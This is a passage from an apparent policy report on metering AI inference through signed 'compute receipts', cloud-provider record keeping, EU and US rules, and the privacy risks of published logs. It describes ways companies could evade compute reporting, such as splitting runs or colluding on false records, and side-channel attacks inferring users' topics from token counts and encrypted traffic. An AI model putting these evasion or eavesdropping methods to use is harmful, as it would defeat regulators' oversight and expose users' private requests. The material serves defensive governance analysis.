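Searching for missing receipts means comparing the provider's log with records the provider did not write, such as rental bills, power readings or customers' own copies. Whoever keeps those records may also have reasons to lie. A metering scheme can rely on any of four record keepers or combine them.

| Keeper | What it sees | What it could falsify | Who could notice |
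|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Requests, answers, model, settings, tokens | Any field; it can also omit whole requests | Customers, auditors who rerun requests, the cloud provider for totals |
| Cloud provider | Its customer, the chips rented, hours, power, network traffic | Chip-hours, type of work, the customer's identity | The provider, from its bills; the electricity supplier; inspectors who count chips |
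| Independent log operator | The receipts or hashes that the provider submits | It can hide or drop entries but not forge the provider's signature | Customers who look for their receipts; anyone who compares signed roots |
| Public authority | What the law makes companies send | The totals it publishes | Companies that kept signed copies; courts; other governments |

An independent log operator sees the least of the four, because it learns only of the inferences that the provider submits. If the provider pays the operator and can switch to another, the operator also has a reason to be lenient.

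A public authority can add up records from several companies, which none of those companies can do alone. Some governments already collect such data. *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions an EU directive under which data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy use and data traffic. About 700 H100s running at full power would reach that level. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures help an authority find large computing sites, but they don't show which models ran there.

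### Four roles for cloud providers

Cloud providers have a continuous view of the chips without being the company that answers the requests. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares them with banks, which check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A few large cloud companies serve many AI developers, so a regulator would have fewer firms to supervise. The proposal gives them four roles:

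- As securers, they protect the building, the machines and the network, so that nobody steals a model's weights.
- As record keepers, they store who rented which chips and for how long.
- As verifiers, they check whether a customer's identity and declared work match what they observe.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

The proposal rated keeping records and cutting off accounts as highly feasible in 2024, because cloud companies already did both. A cloud provider could block a particular model only if it read the customer's code or data. In the running example, the provider could shut down the whole service, but it could not block an unapproved model and leave Maverick running.

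The proposal is based partly on six interviews with cloud companies and on their published privacy policies. It sorts the available data by how easily a customer could distort them:

| Data | In the example | Does the cloud provider have them? | Can the customer distort them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Company name, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, many of them |
| Billing records | 64 H100s for 24 hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
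| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some cloud providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the work | Code, weights, requests | No | – |

Billing records are the hardest for the AI provider to falsify because the cloud company writes them, but that also makes them easy for the cloud company to falsify.

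### Telling training from inference

The number of chips a customer rents rules out some kinds of work. A customer with 64 chips can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but one that orders tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them may well intend to. The cloud provider can then look at how the chips are used. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicted that large training runs in 2024 would keep chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet.

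The example provider's service would look quite different. Each server holds a full copy of Maverick, so little data needs to pass between servers. Requests and answers cross the internet connection all day, and the chips are busier when customers are awake.

Software can learn such differences. The proposal cites classifiers that were trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs in an MIT data set and could distinguish AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers got similar results on scientific computing jobs, in some cases from power readings alone. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so classifying jobs in real data centres would probably be harder. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high. At that rate, a cloud provider that classified 2,000 large jobs a month would get 100 wrong, and some of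 those mistakes could lead it to report an innocent customer to the government.

For this reason, the proposal has the customer first declare what it will do with the chips. The software then compares the declaration with the measurements, and staff investigate the doubtful cases, so the classifier doesn't decide alone. A customer with a strong enough motive can still try to disguise its work, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a bank's automatic reports.

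Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A cloud provider would be right to label the trial runs as inference, although their purpose is to build a new model. Network traffic can help identify such runs. If a company's chips appear to generate billions of tokens a day but almost nothing leaves the data centre, the company is probably not serving outside customers. It could send out meaningless data to hide this, so this check is useful mainly for companies that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

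### Estimating how much computing took place

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes two ways to estimate how much computing a customer does. The theoretical estimate requires only billing data. It uses the chips' rated speed, the rental time and an assumed utilisation, as in the earlier calculation for the 64 chips.

The empirical estimate uses measurements from the machines. Counters in the chips record how many instructions the chips have carried out, and the cloud provider may also be able to measure how much data moves in and out of memory. These figures are more precise but still set only an upper limit for any one job, because the counters don't show what each operation was for.

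Nvidia's confidential mode blocks detailed profiling, so a scheme that also uses sealed servers would have to rely on power readings and rental hours for the cloud provider's records.

A customer can also divide its work among several clouds. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for training at 10^26 operations. If a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among three cloud companies, each one records 4 × 10^25 and has nothing to report. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that cloud companies estimate how fast a customer computes as well as the total. A customer that computes fast enough to pass the threshold within a few months would attract attention even if it moved to another cloud halfway through. For work that runs on several clouds at once, someone has to combine the records, which is a good argument for giving an authority or a shared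 body at least the totals.

### Tokens, models and users

The cloud provider in the example doesn't see tokens. It does meter the data that leave its machines, and this can serve as a rough substitute. With one token per 200-byte message, the meter should show 600 gigabytes of answers a day. A reading of 660 gigabytes would suggest

60 × 10^9 bytes / 200 bytes = 300 million extra tokens

or a million answers without receipts. The provider could defeat this check by packing several tokens into each message, so a regulator would have to fix the message format. The check also misses everything that the provider's own staff and software generate inside the data centre.

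The cloud provider can't identify the model either. Measurements may show that the chips are running a large language model, but the model's name and weights are part of the customer data that the provider normally has no right to inspect. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers letting cloud companies read customers' code and data for this purpose but prefers attestation from sealed hardware.

The cloud provider knows that the example company rents 64 chips, but it has no account for any of the users who send the 10 million requests. If the company rented its chips from a reseller, which had rented them from a large cloud, the large cloud's records would show only the reseller.

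A cloud company sees more when it sells access to models itself, as Amazon does through Bedrock, because it then knows the model, the token counts and the customer's account. But this also makes it the AI provider, so its log is no longer an outside check.

### Conflicts of interest

A cloud provider has a commercial reason to protect any large customer, and a much stronger one if it has also invested in that customer. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* gave OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January of that year. The proposal warns that closely linked companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress in AI.

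An invented case shows how large those incentives could be. Suppose a cloud company owns 20 per cent of a developer, and an honest report would lead a regulator to halt a project, which would lower the developer's value by $10 billion. Honesty would cost the cloud company $2 billion, not counting lost rent. If a false report had a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the formula for penalties used for false answers gives

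0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × S < 0, so S > $18 billion

where S is the penalty. Few regulators could impose a fine of that size. Raising the chance of discovery to 50 per cent would lower the required penalty to $2 billion, so a scheme gains more from better checks than from higher fines.

Governments can also pressure cloud companies, which matters most for a treaty. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work when directed. It also reports that the United States used its foreign intelligence law in 2022 to order Microsoft to give access to more than 40,000 accounts. A state that can force a company to hand over data may also be able to force it to falsify records. An inspector should therefore give a record from the other side's cloud company little more weight than a statement from its government.

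### Developers that run their own machines

Some developers have no cloud provider. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and Meta uses most of its computing internally. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes giving them the same duties as cloud providers, so that a company couldn't avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. The regulator would then have a record, but one written by the company it is examining.

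Outside evidence then has to come from other businesses. The proposal suggests a register in which sellers report every transfer of advanced AI chips, and an electricity supplier can provide an independent meter reading. If 64 H100s are registered at a site, they use about 1,075 kilowatt-hours a day at full power. Even if cooling and other equipment doubled that, a daily reading of 5,000 kilowatt-hours would suggest that the site contained chips missing from the register.

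Neither source distinguishes one use of the chips from another. A company with 100,000 registered chips could serve customers with half of them and train a secret model with the rest, and its electricity bill would look normal. The attestation, power sensors and network gateways that inspectors can install therefore matter more for such companies than for a company that rents from an unrelated cloud.

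### Making a false record harder to keep

The simplest protection is to compare two records whose keepers can't adjust them to match. Each evening, the example provider could commit to its totals for requests and tokens, and the cloud provider to its figures for chip-hours and outgoing data. Both would send a hash to a public log before either saw the other's numbers. If only one of them lied, it would have to guess what the other had recorded, but the comparison wouldn't detect a lie they had agreed on in advance.

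Collusion is harder to keep up when the false figures must match the companies' accounts. If the cloud provider reports 1,000 chip-hours but bills for 1,536, an auditor can find the difference in the invoices, bank payments and tax returns. This check works less well between business partners that pay each other in cloud credits or shares.

*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends spot checks of cloud companies and a reporting channel for whistleblowers. In the longer term, it suggests licences that depend on compliance, rules that ensure enough independence between cloud companies and their customers, and limits on the closest partnerships. Whistleblowers can be surprisingly effective if many people have to know about the fraud. If 30 employees know and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

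1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

This assumes that the employees decide independently, and people who have chosen to take part in a fraud may be much less willing to report it.

Receipts held by customers are the only protection on this list that doesn't depend on either company. But they cover only public use, and someone has to collect and compare them.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act already requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic recording of events. Article 19 requires them to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

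These duties would apply to very little of the running example. The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit. "Provider" also has a different meaning in the Act. If a software firm built a recruitment tool on the example company's service, the firm would normally be the provider of the high-risk system, an employer using the tool would be the deployer, and the example company would only supply the model. Article 12 is meant to make a system's operation traceable and does not require token counts, the amount of computing or a hash of the weights. Receipts could form part of an Article 12 log and would be easy to store, since six months of the example provider's receipts come to about 550 gigabytes.

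None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The amendment also allows exceptions. A system lawfully on the market before its date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For regulated products, the European Commission may limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

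### Customer checks in US law

The United States came close to requiring cloud companies to keep records in 2024. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying the identity of foreign cloud customers. Executive Order 14110 later added a reporting requirement for foreign customers that trained large AI models. The department published a proposal covering both in January 2024.

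Under that proposal, US cloud companies would have been responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance as well as their own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). This would have closed part of the gap that resellers create. The proposal would have identified the companies that rented computing, but not the people who sent questions to a model running on it. It also defined cloud services very broadly, including services such as proxy servers and domain name lookup, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues note in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Critics, including a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, had objected that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, threaten privacy and make US cloud companies less competitive.

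No final rule appears to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. The president revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. The legal basis for identity checks seems to remain, because a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) still lists the older order among the government's measures against cyberattacks.

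Export controls have since taken over part of the task. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register made customer checks a condition for some chip exports to China and Macau, to stop recipients from giving unauthorised parties remote access. A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives remote access to a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

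The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. The example provider's 64 chips total about 1 million units, so renting all of them to a Chinese company would not reach the threshold unless the company also used other chips at the same or linked data centres.

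Chip exporters have to ask about the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns each one. The checks should also cover customers who get access through an intermediary. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

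These records would show who had access to the chips but not what they used them for, and parts of the rule depend on use. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for companies from the restricted countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A data centre that wants to rely on the exemption will therefore need some evidence of what its customers run, and workload classification could supply part of that evidence.

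The rule may not last in its present form, since it is an interim rule open for comment until January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

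### Keeping, reporting and publishing

None of these laws requires a company to publish its records, and a metering scheme need not require it either. A company can keep a log private, hand over parts of it on request, send regular reports to an authority, or publish it. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats keeping records and reporting them as separate duties. It proposes that, in many cases, cloud companies store information and release it only when the government already has a legal right to it, and that they report routinely only in cases such as large training runs.

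The example provider could reasonably keep all 10 million receipts, report daily totals to the regulator and publish only the root of the log's hash tree. The published root makes any later change to the receipts detectable without revealing their contents. If a January request is disputed in March, the customer and the provider can open just that receipt.

Thieves can steal stored records, and courts can order a company to hand over chat logs. The provider should therefore store the text of requests and answers for a shorter time than the receipts. It should keep the text long enough for the auditor to draw a sample and rerun it, perhaps a few weeks. Once the provider deletes the text, the receipts can still support the totals, but nobody will be able to rerun the requests.

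### Someone has to read the records

A complete and accurate log has little effect if nobody examines it. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a RAND proposal, discusses this problem in a neighbouring field. Companies that make DNA to order can't easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a safe purpose or to cause harm. The proposal would have AI design tools produce a signed record of how each sequence came about, using keys held in hardware, hash-linked entries and an append-only log.

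Compute receipts use nearly the same components, which Berke and colleagues consider mature. They see greater obstacles in the lack of an institution to run the shared infrastructure, costs that would fall unevenly on researchers, and the limited capacity of the bodies that receive the records to review them and act. They recommend that policymakers commission a design for the governing institutions before anyone invests more in the technology.

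In the running example, if automatic rules flagged one receipt in a thousand, the regulator would have 10,000 cases a day to review from this small provider alone. At ten minutes each, they would take about 1,670 hours, or a full working day for more than 200 people. If the regulator instead checked a random sample of 3,000 receipts a day, one person could review the 30 or so false alarms in five hours.

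Investigating a serious mismatch would take longer than ten minutes, and the reviewer would need the power to demand the stored text, question staff and inspect the machines. When the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, one reason it gave was that national authorities had been set up late. Before a government requires providers to issue compute receipts, it should decide which office will receive the alarms and what that office may demand.

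## What published records reveal about users

If the example provider published all 10 million receipts a day, a stranger could learn about its users by combining the fields with other information, even though the sample receipt has no name, account number or text on it. The table shows what each field reveals if the provider publishes it exactly as it appears on the sample.

| Field | What a stranger can learn about the user |
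|---|---|
| Receipt number | Nothing, if it is random |
| Time | When someone used the service, to the second |
| Provider and model names | Which service a person uses, once the stranger has found their receipt |
| Weight hash | Nothing beyond the model's name |
| Configuration hash | Which app sent the request, if each app has its own system prompt |
| Request hash | The whole request, if the stranger can guess it |
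| Answer hash | The whole answer, if it is short or predictable |
| Token counts | The length of the request and answer, and sometimes the language or the result |
| Settings | Which receipts come from the same software, if it uses an unusual temperature or always the same seed |
| Signature | Nothing |

The configuration hash can reveal which app a request came from. Suppose a clinic's app for HIV patients runs on the example provider's service with its own system prompt. All the app's receipts have the same configuration hash, so anyone who uses it once can identify every other request from the app.

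Publishing the account field that Dean and Larsen want in internal logs would be worse, because it would link all of a user's receipts even if a random code replaced the account name. A stranger who recognised one receipt could then find the rest.

### Guessing a request from its hash

Suppose a stranger wants to know which requests ask about a disease. They write 1,000 versions of the question, such as "What are the symptoms of ...?", and complete each with the names of 10,000 diseases. This gives 10 million candidates. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash them all in

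10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.01 seconds

The stranger then looks for the results among the published request hashes. The same list also works on every later day's receipts.

A long personal letter is safe from this attack because nobody could guess every word of it. The answer hash is weakest for one-word answers, such as "yes" or "fraud". But the stranger could also test longer answers, because Maverick's weights are public. They could run a guessed question with the temperature and seed on the receipt, then check whether the hash of the result matches. Rounding differences would often, but not always, prevent a match for a 300-token answer.

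The provider can prevent all this by publishing commitments instead of plain hashes. Each commitment includes a 32-byte secret number, so the stranger would have to try up to 2^256 values for every candidate question. Each receipt needs new numbers, because a customer who knew a reused one could test guesses about other people's requests. The request and the answer also need separate numbers, so that someone can reveal either without exposing the other.

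The customer needs these numbers to show that a saved request matches its receipt, and an auditor needs them to confirm that the provider has supplied the right text for a rerun. If only the customer kept them, the auditor couldn't check the receipts of customers who refused to help. If only the provider kept them, it could claim to have lost the ones for receipts it didn't want checked. The provider should therefore send both numbers to the customer with the answer. It should also store its own copies, which take 640 megabytes a day, beside the text, and a missing number should count as a failed check.

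*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes audit records that are all the same size, because the length of an ordinary log entry can reveal what it is about. A long entry in a hospital's log might, for example, concern a scan. Unlike some published designs, Kao's basic design adds no random number, so each field is a plain hash of part of the event. If one field were the hash of a token count, a stranger could find the count by trying every number from 1 to 100,000 in a ten-thousandth of a second. Kao lets designers decide what goes into each hash and warns that poor choices could undermine privacy.

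### Finding one person's receipt

Commitments hide the text but not the time or the token counts. At 116 requests a second, about 116 receipts have the same timestamp. Real requests vary in length, unlike those in the running example. Even if there were only 1,000 equally likely pairs of input and output counts, the chance that none of the other 115 receipts had the same pair would be

(1 − 1/1,000)^115 ≈ 89%

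Some pairs are much more common than others, but there are far more than 1,000 of them, so the exact time and counts would probably make most receipts unique.

A manager who saw an employee using a chatbot at 14:03 and later obtained the answer could count its tokens and use the count to find its receipt among the about 7,000 from that minute. The manager would learn little from that receipt alone. The harm comes when an account code, a rare setting or a configuration hash links it to the employee's other receipts.

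Encrypting receipts doesn't hide all of an agent's activity. In the *Notarized Agents* design, the service that an AI agent calls encrypts the body of each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. But the public part identifies the service's signing key and contains a hash of the agent's access token. That hash is the same on every receipt for the token, so anyone can count the receipts and see which services the agent called.

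### What token counts reveal

Token counts can expose information even to someone who cannot read the text. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) shows that they can reveal which language a person is translating into. Models split some languages into more tokens than others, so each language has a typical number of bytes per token. The length of a translation relative to the original also varies by language. The researchers measured both ratios on 1,000 translations into each language and compared them with the ratios for a user's requests. Across three translation models, they identified the language with an average precision of 77 to 83 per cent. For Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Korean and Arabic, precision was close to 100 per cent.

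They also inferred the results of classification tasks. A model that judges whether a review is positive or negative and explains its decision may write more for one result than for the other. When the examples in the prompt increased this difference, the attack succeeded 72 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The attacker has to know the task, but a configuration hash that identifies the app could reveal it.

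Customers need both token and character counts to check their bills, but a stranger who sees both on a receipt can calculate roughly the ratio that revealed the language. The provider should therefore include both counts in the customer's own copy but not publish them together.

### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without any receipt. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether size and timing were enough to reveal the topic.

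Researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training. The score combined the share of target conversations a program found with the share of its alarms that were correct, and a perfect score was 100 per cent. According to the paper's text, scores were above 98 per cent for 17 of the 28 models, but its results table lists 13 at 98 or more and 17 above 97. The score for Llama 4 Maverick, as served by Groq, was 99.7 per cent.

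Real eavesdroppers would be looking for rare conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated how well the programs would work if only one in 10,000 conversations were about the target topic. For 17 models, the programs could find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm. For eight of those models, including Maverick, they could find half.

These estimates depend on a small number of test questions. For four of the other models, the share of correct alarms fell from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the program had to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would explain this drop:

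0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,340) ≈ 10.5%

A perfect result means that a program made no mistakes on perhaps a few thousand questions. It could still make many on 10 million requests a day. But even if only 10.5 per cent of flagged conversations were about the topic, that would help a government looking for dissidents, because the rate among all conversations is one in 10,000.

The researchers began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's summary of the study, explains that OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each message, in a field called "obfuscation". Mistral does something similar.

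McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Remedy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake messages typically double or triple the traffic. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test. Microsoft no longer considers the attack practical against its service, but a score of 92.9 per cent suggests that the traffic still reveals a good deal.

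In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. They identified the model 97.7 per cent of the time. They identified which of six kinds of request the user had sent, such as a summary or a piece of code, 76.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 17 per cent of the time. Real traffic would be harder to classify, because their program only had to choose from a known list and each kind of request had just ten prompts.

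Published receipts could undo part of the providers' fixes. Sending tokens in groups hides how many there are from an eavesdropper. But if the provider publishes each answer's exact token count and completion time, an eavesdropper who saw an answer end at 14:03:07 can look for its count among the receipts for that second.

### The ChatGPT log orders

The text of requests and answers reveals far more than any receipt, and a provider that stores this text may have to hand it over. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over ChatGPT's answers. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs, but on 13 May she ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

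According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most customers of the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. OpenAI normally removes these users' deleted chats and API data within 30 days. The order did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose requests and answers OpenAI never stores. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September for the case, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

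The publishers also wanted to read older conversations. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million, with personal identifiers removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that a whole conversation reveals much more than a single question and answer. In its first formal objection, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's answers, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. In a second objection, OpenAI (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court.

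Wang refused to reconsider. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk, given that identifiers were removed and a protective order was in place. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but she rejected this too. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decisions on 5 January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

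In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that they also claim OpenAI made the data it handed over unusable for analysis. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

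Removing names only partly protects users. South (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* that readers can often still infer details such as drug use from redacted text.

The case also shows that a court can suspend a deletion policy. If the example provider kept text for 14 days, it would normally hold 140 million requests. Under an order like Wang's, which applied for 136 days, it would accumulate about 1.4 billion.

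### Duties to delete and promises not to keep

Privacy law limits the records that metering relies on. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Replacing a name with a code generally doesn't exempt the data from these rules if someone can link the code back to the person. A law that required receipts would give providers a legal reason to keep them, but probably not to keep more detail than metering needs.

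The regulation also lets people ask a company to delete their data, with some exceptions. This is hard to do in a transparency log because the operator can't remove an entry unnoticed. If the entry is a commitment, the provider can leave it in the log and delete the text and its own copies of the random numbers. Nobody can then test guesses against that commitment unless the customer's copies of the random numbers leak.

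Contracts can be stricter than the law. Many business customers pay for a promise that the provider won't store their text, and they may leave if it can't honor it. Willison thought the May 2025 order put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, because API customers might switch to providers whose retention policies no court had overridden.

A provider can still issue receipts to customers with zero-retention agreements, since a receipt contains no text. But an auditor can't rerun their requests later unless the customers have kept the text. One solution is to choose which requests to rerun as soon as the provider signs each receipt. A random number that the provider couldn't predict would determine whether a sealed server reruns the request before deleting it.

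### What each remedy lets a checker verify

| Remedy | What a checker can still verify | What the checker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only commitments | Customers can find their own receipts; an auditor can check any receipt the provider opens | The public can't add up usage |
| Publish coarse times and counts | Anyone can calculate totals quite accurately | Customers can't check exact bills from the public copy |
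| Delete text after a few weeks | Totals, and disputes in which the customer kept the text | Nobody can rerun older requests from the provider's records |
| Rerun requests in a sealed audit room | Whether sampled answers came from the claimed model | The auditor can't read the text to investigate something unexpected |
| Publish totals with random noise | Overall usage and trends | Single requests and small groups |

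Coarse records make it harder to single out a request. If the provider published only the hour of each request, about 417,000 receipts would have the same time. If it also rounded both token counts to the nearest hundred, and most requests fell into ten bands for each count, there would be 100 combinations with an average of about 4,200 receipts each. Very long requests would still stand out, so the provider should group them and publish only their sum.

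Rounding hardly affects the totals, because the errors mostly cancel out. One rounded count is typically off by about 29 tokens. Over 10 million answers, the typical error in the total is

29 × √10,000,000 ≈ 92,000 tokens

out of 3 billion, or 0.003 per cent. If the provider always rounded up, it would instead add about 500 million tokens, or 17 per cent.

A sealed audit room hides the text from the auditor, but its results can still leak information. An auditor who could ask any yes-or-no question about a conversation could tell a million possibilities apart with only 20 answers. The provider and the auditor should agree on a short list of permitted checks, such as whether the rerun matched. South argues that tools such as zero-knowledge proofs and sealed hardware can help reconcile privacy with auditing. In the New York Times case, a sealed room might have let the publishers' software search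 all 20 million conversations and release only the matches.

### Adding noise to a total

Even a total can expose someone. If a provider publishes the number of requests from a small town on two days, and only one resident has changed their habits, the difference reveals that person's usage. Differential privacy limits this risk by making a published figure almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. For any two logs that differ only in one user's records, and any set of results S, it requires that

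P(result from the first log is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the second log is in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including a user's records can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.72.

To publish its daily number of requests this way, the example provider first counts at most 100 requests from each user. Adding or removing one user can then change the total by no more than 100. The provider then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The scale b is

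b = largest change from one user / ε = 100 / 1 = 100

Moving the total by 100 changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(100/100), or about 2.72, which is the most the definition allows.

If the total after the cap is 10,000,000 and the noise is −73, the provider publishes 9,999,927. In 95 per cent of cases, the noise is no larger than 100 × ln 20, or about 300 requests. That is 0.003 per cent of the total, which a regulator can ignore.

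The cap can cause a much bigger error. If 2,000 business customers send 1,000 requests a day each, a cap of 100 leaves out 1.8 million requests. A cap of 1,000 would count them all but raise the noise to about 3,000 requests, or 0.03 per cent of 10 million. The provider should set the cap high enough for its ordinary heavy users.

Repeated publication also weakens privacy. If the provider publishes a figure with ε = 1 every day for 30 days, the combined guarantee for someone who uses the service daily is ε = 30, which offers practically no protection. To keep ε at 1 for the whole month, the provider can use ε = 1/30 each day. The noise scale then rises to 3,000, and the noise is usually below 9,000 requests, still only 0.09 per cent of the daily total. Small groups are harder to report. The clinic's app makes perhaps 200 requests a day, so even one day's noise at ε = 1 could be larger than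 the true number.

Outsiders can't tell whether a provider has reported a noisy total honestly, because it could choose the noise to suit itself. If the noise has a scale of 100, this would hide only a few hundred requests, but outsiders still can't confirm from the published figure that the provider started from the true count. An auditor should therefore see the exact total in confidence. The auditor and provider can also generate the noise jointly, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for their gateway's random numbers.

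## What records reveal about companies and who bears the cost

Adding noise to a published total protects users but not the company. If the example provider publishes 9,999,927 requests instead of 10,000,000, its rivals still know how much business it does. They can work out much more from public prices and their own experience of running the same model.

### What a rival could work out

Suppose the provider charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens (invented prices). It handles 7 billion input and 3 billion output tokens a day, so a rival can estimate its revenue:

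7,000 × $0.20 + 3,000 × $0.60 = $3,200 a day

That is about $1.17 million a year. The estimate is too high if large customers get discounts. But if the provider also reports its revenue, the rival can calculate the average discount from the two figures.

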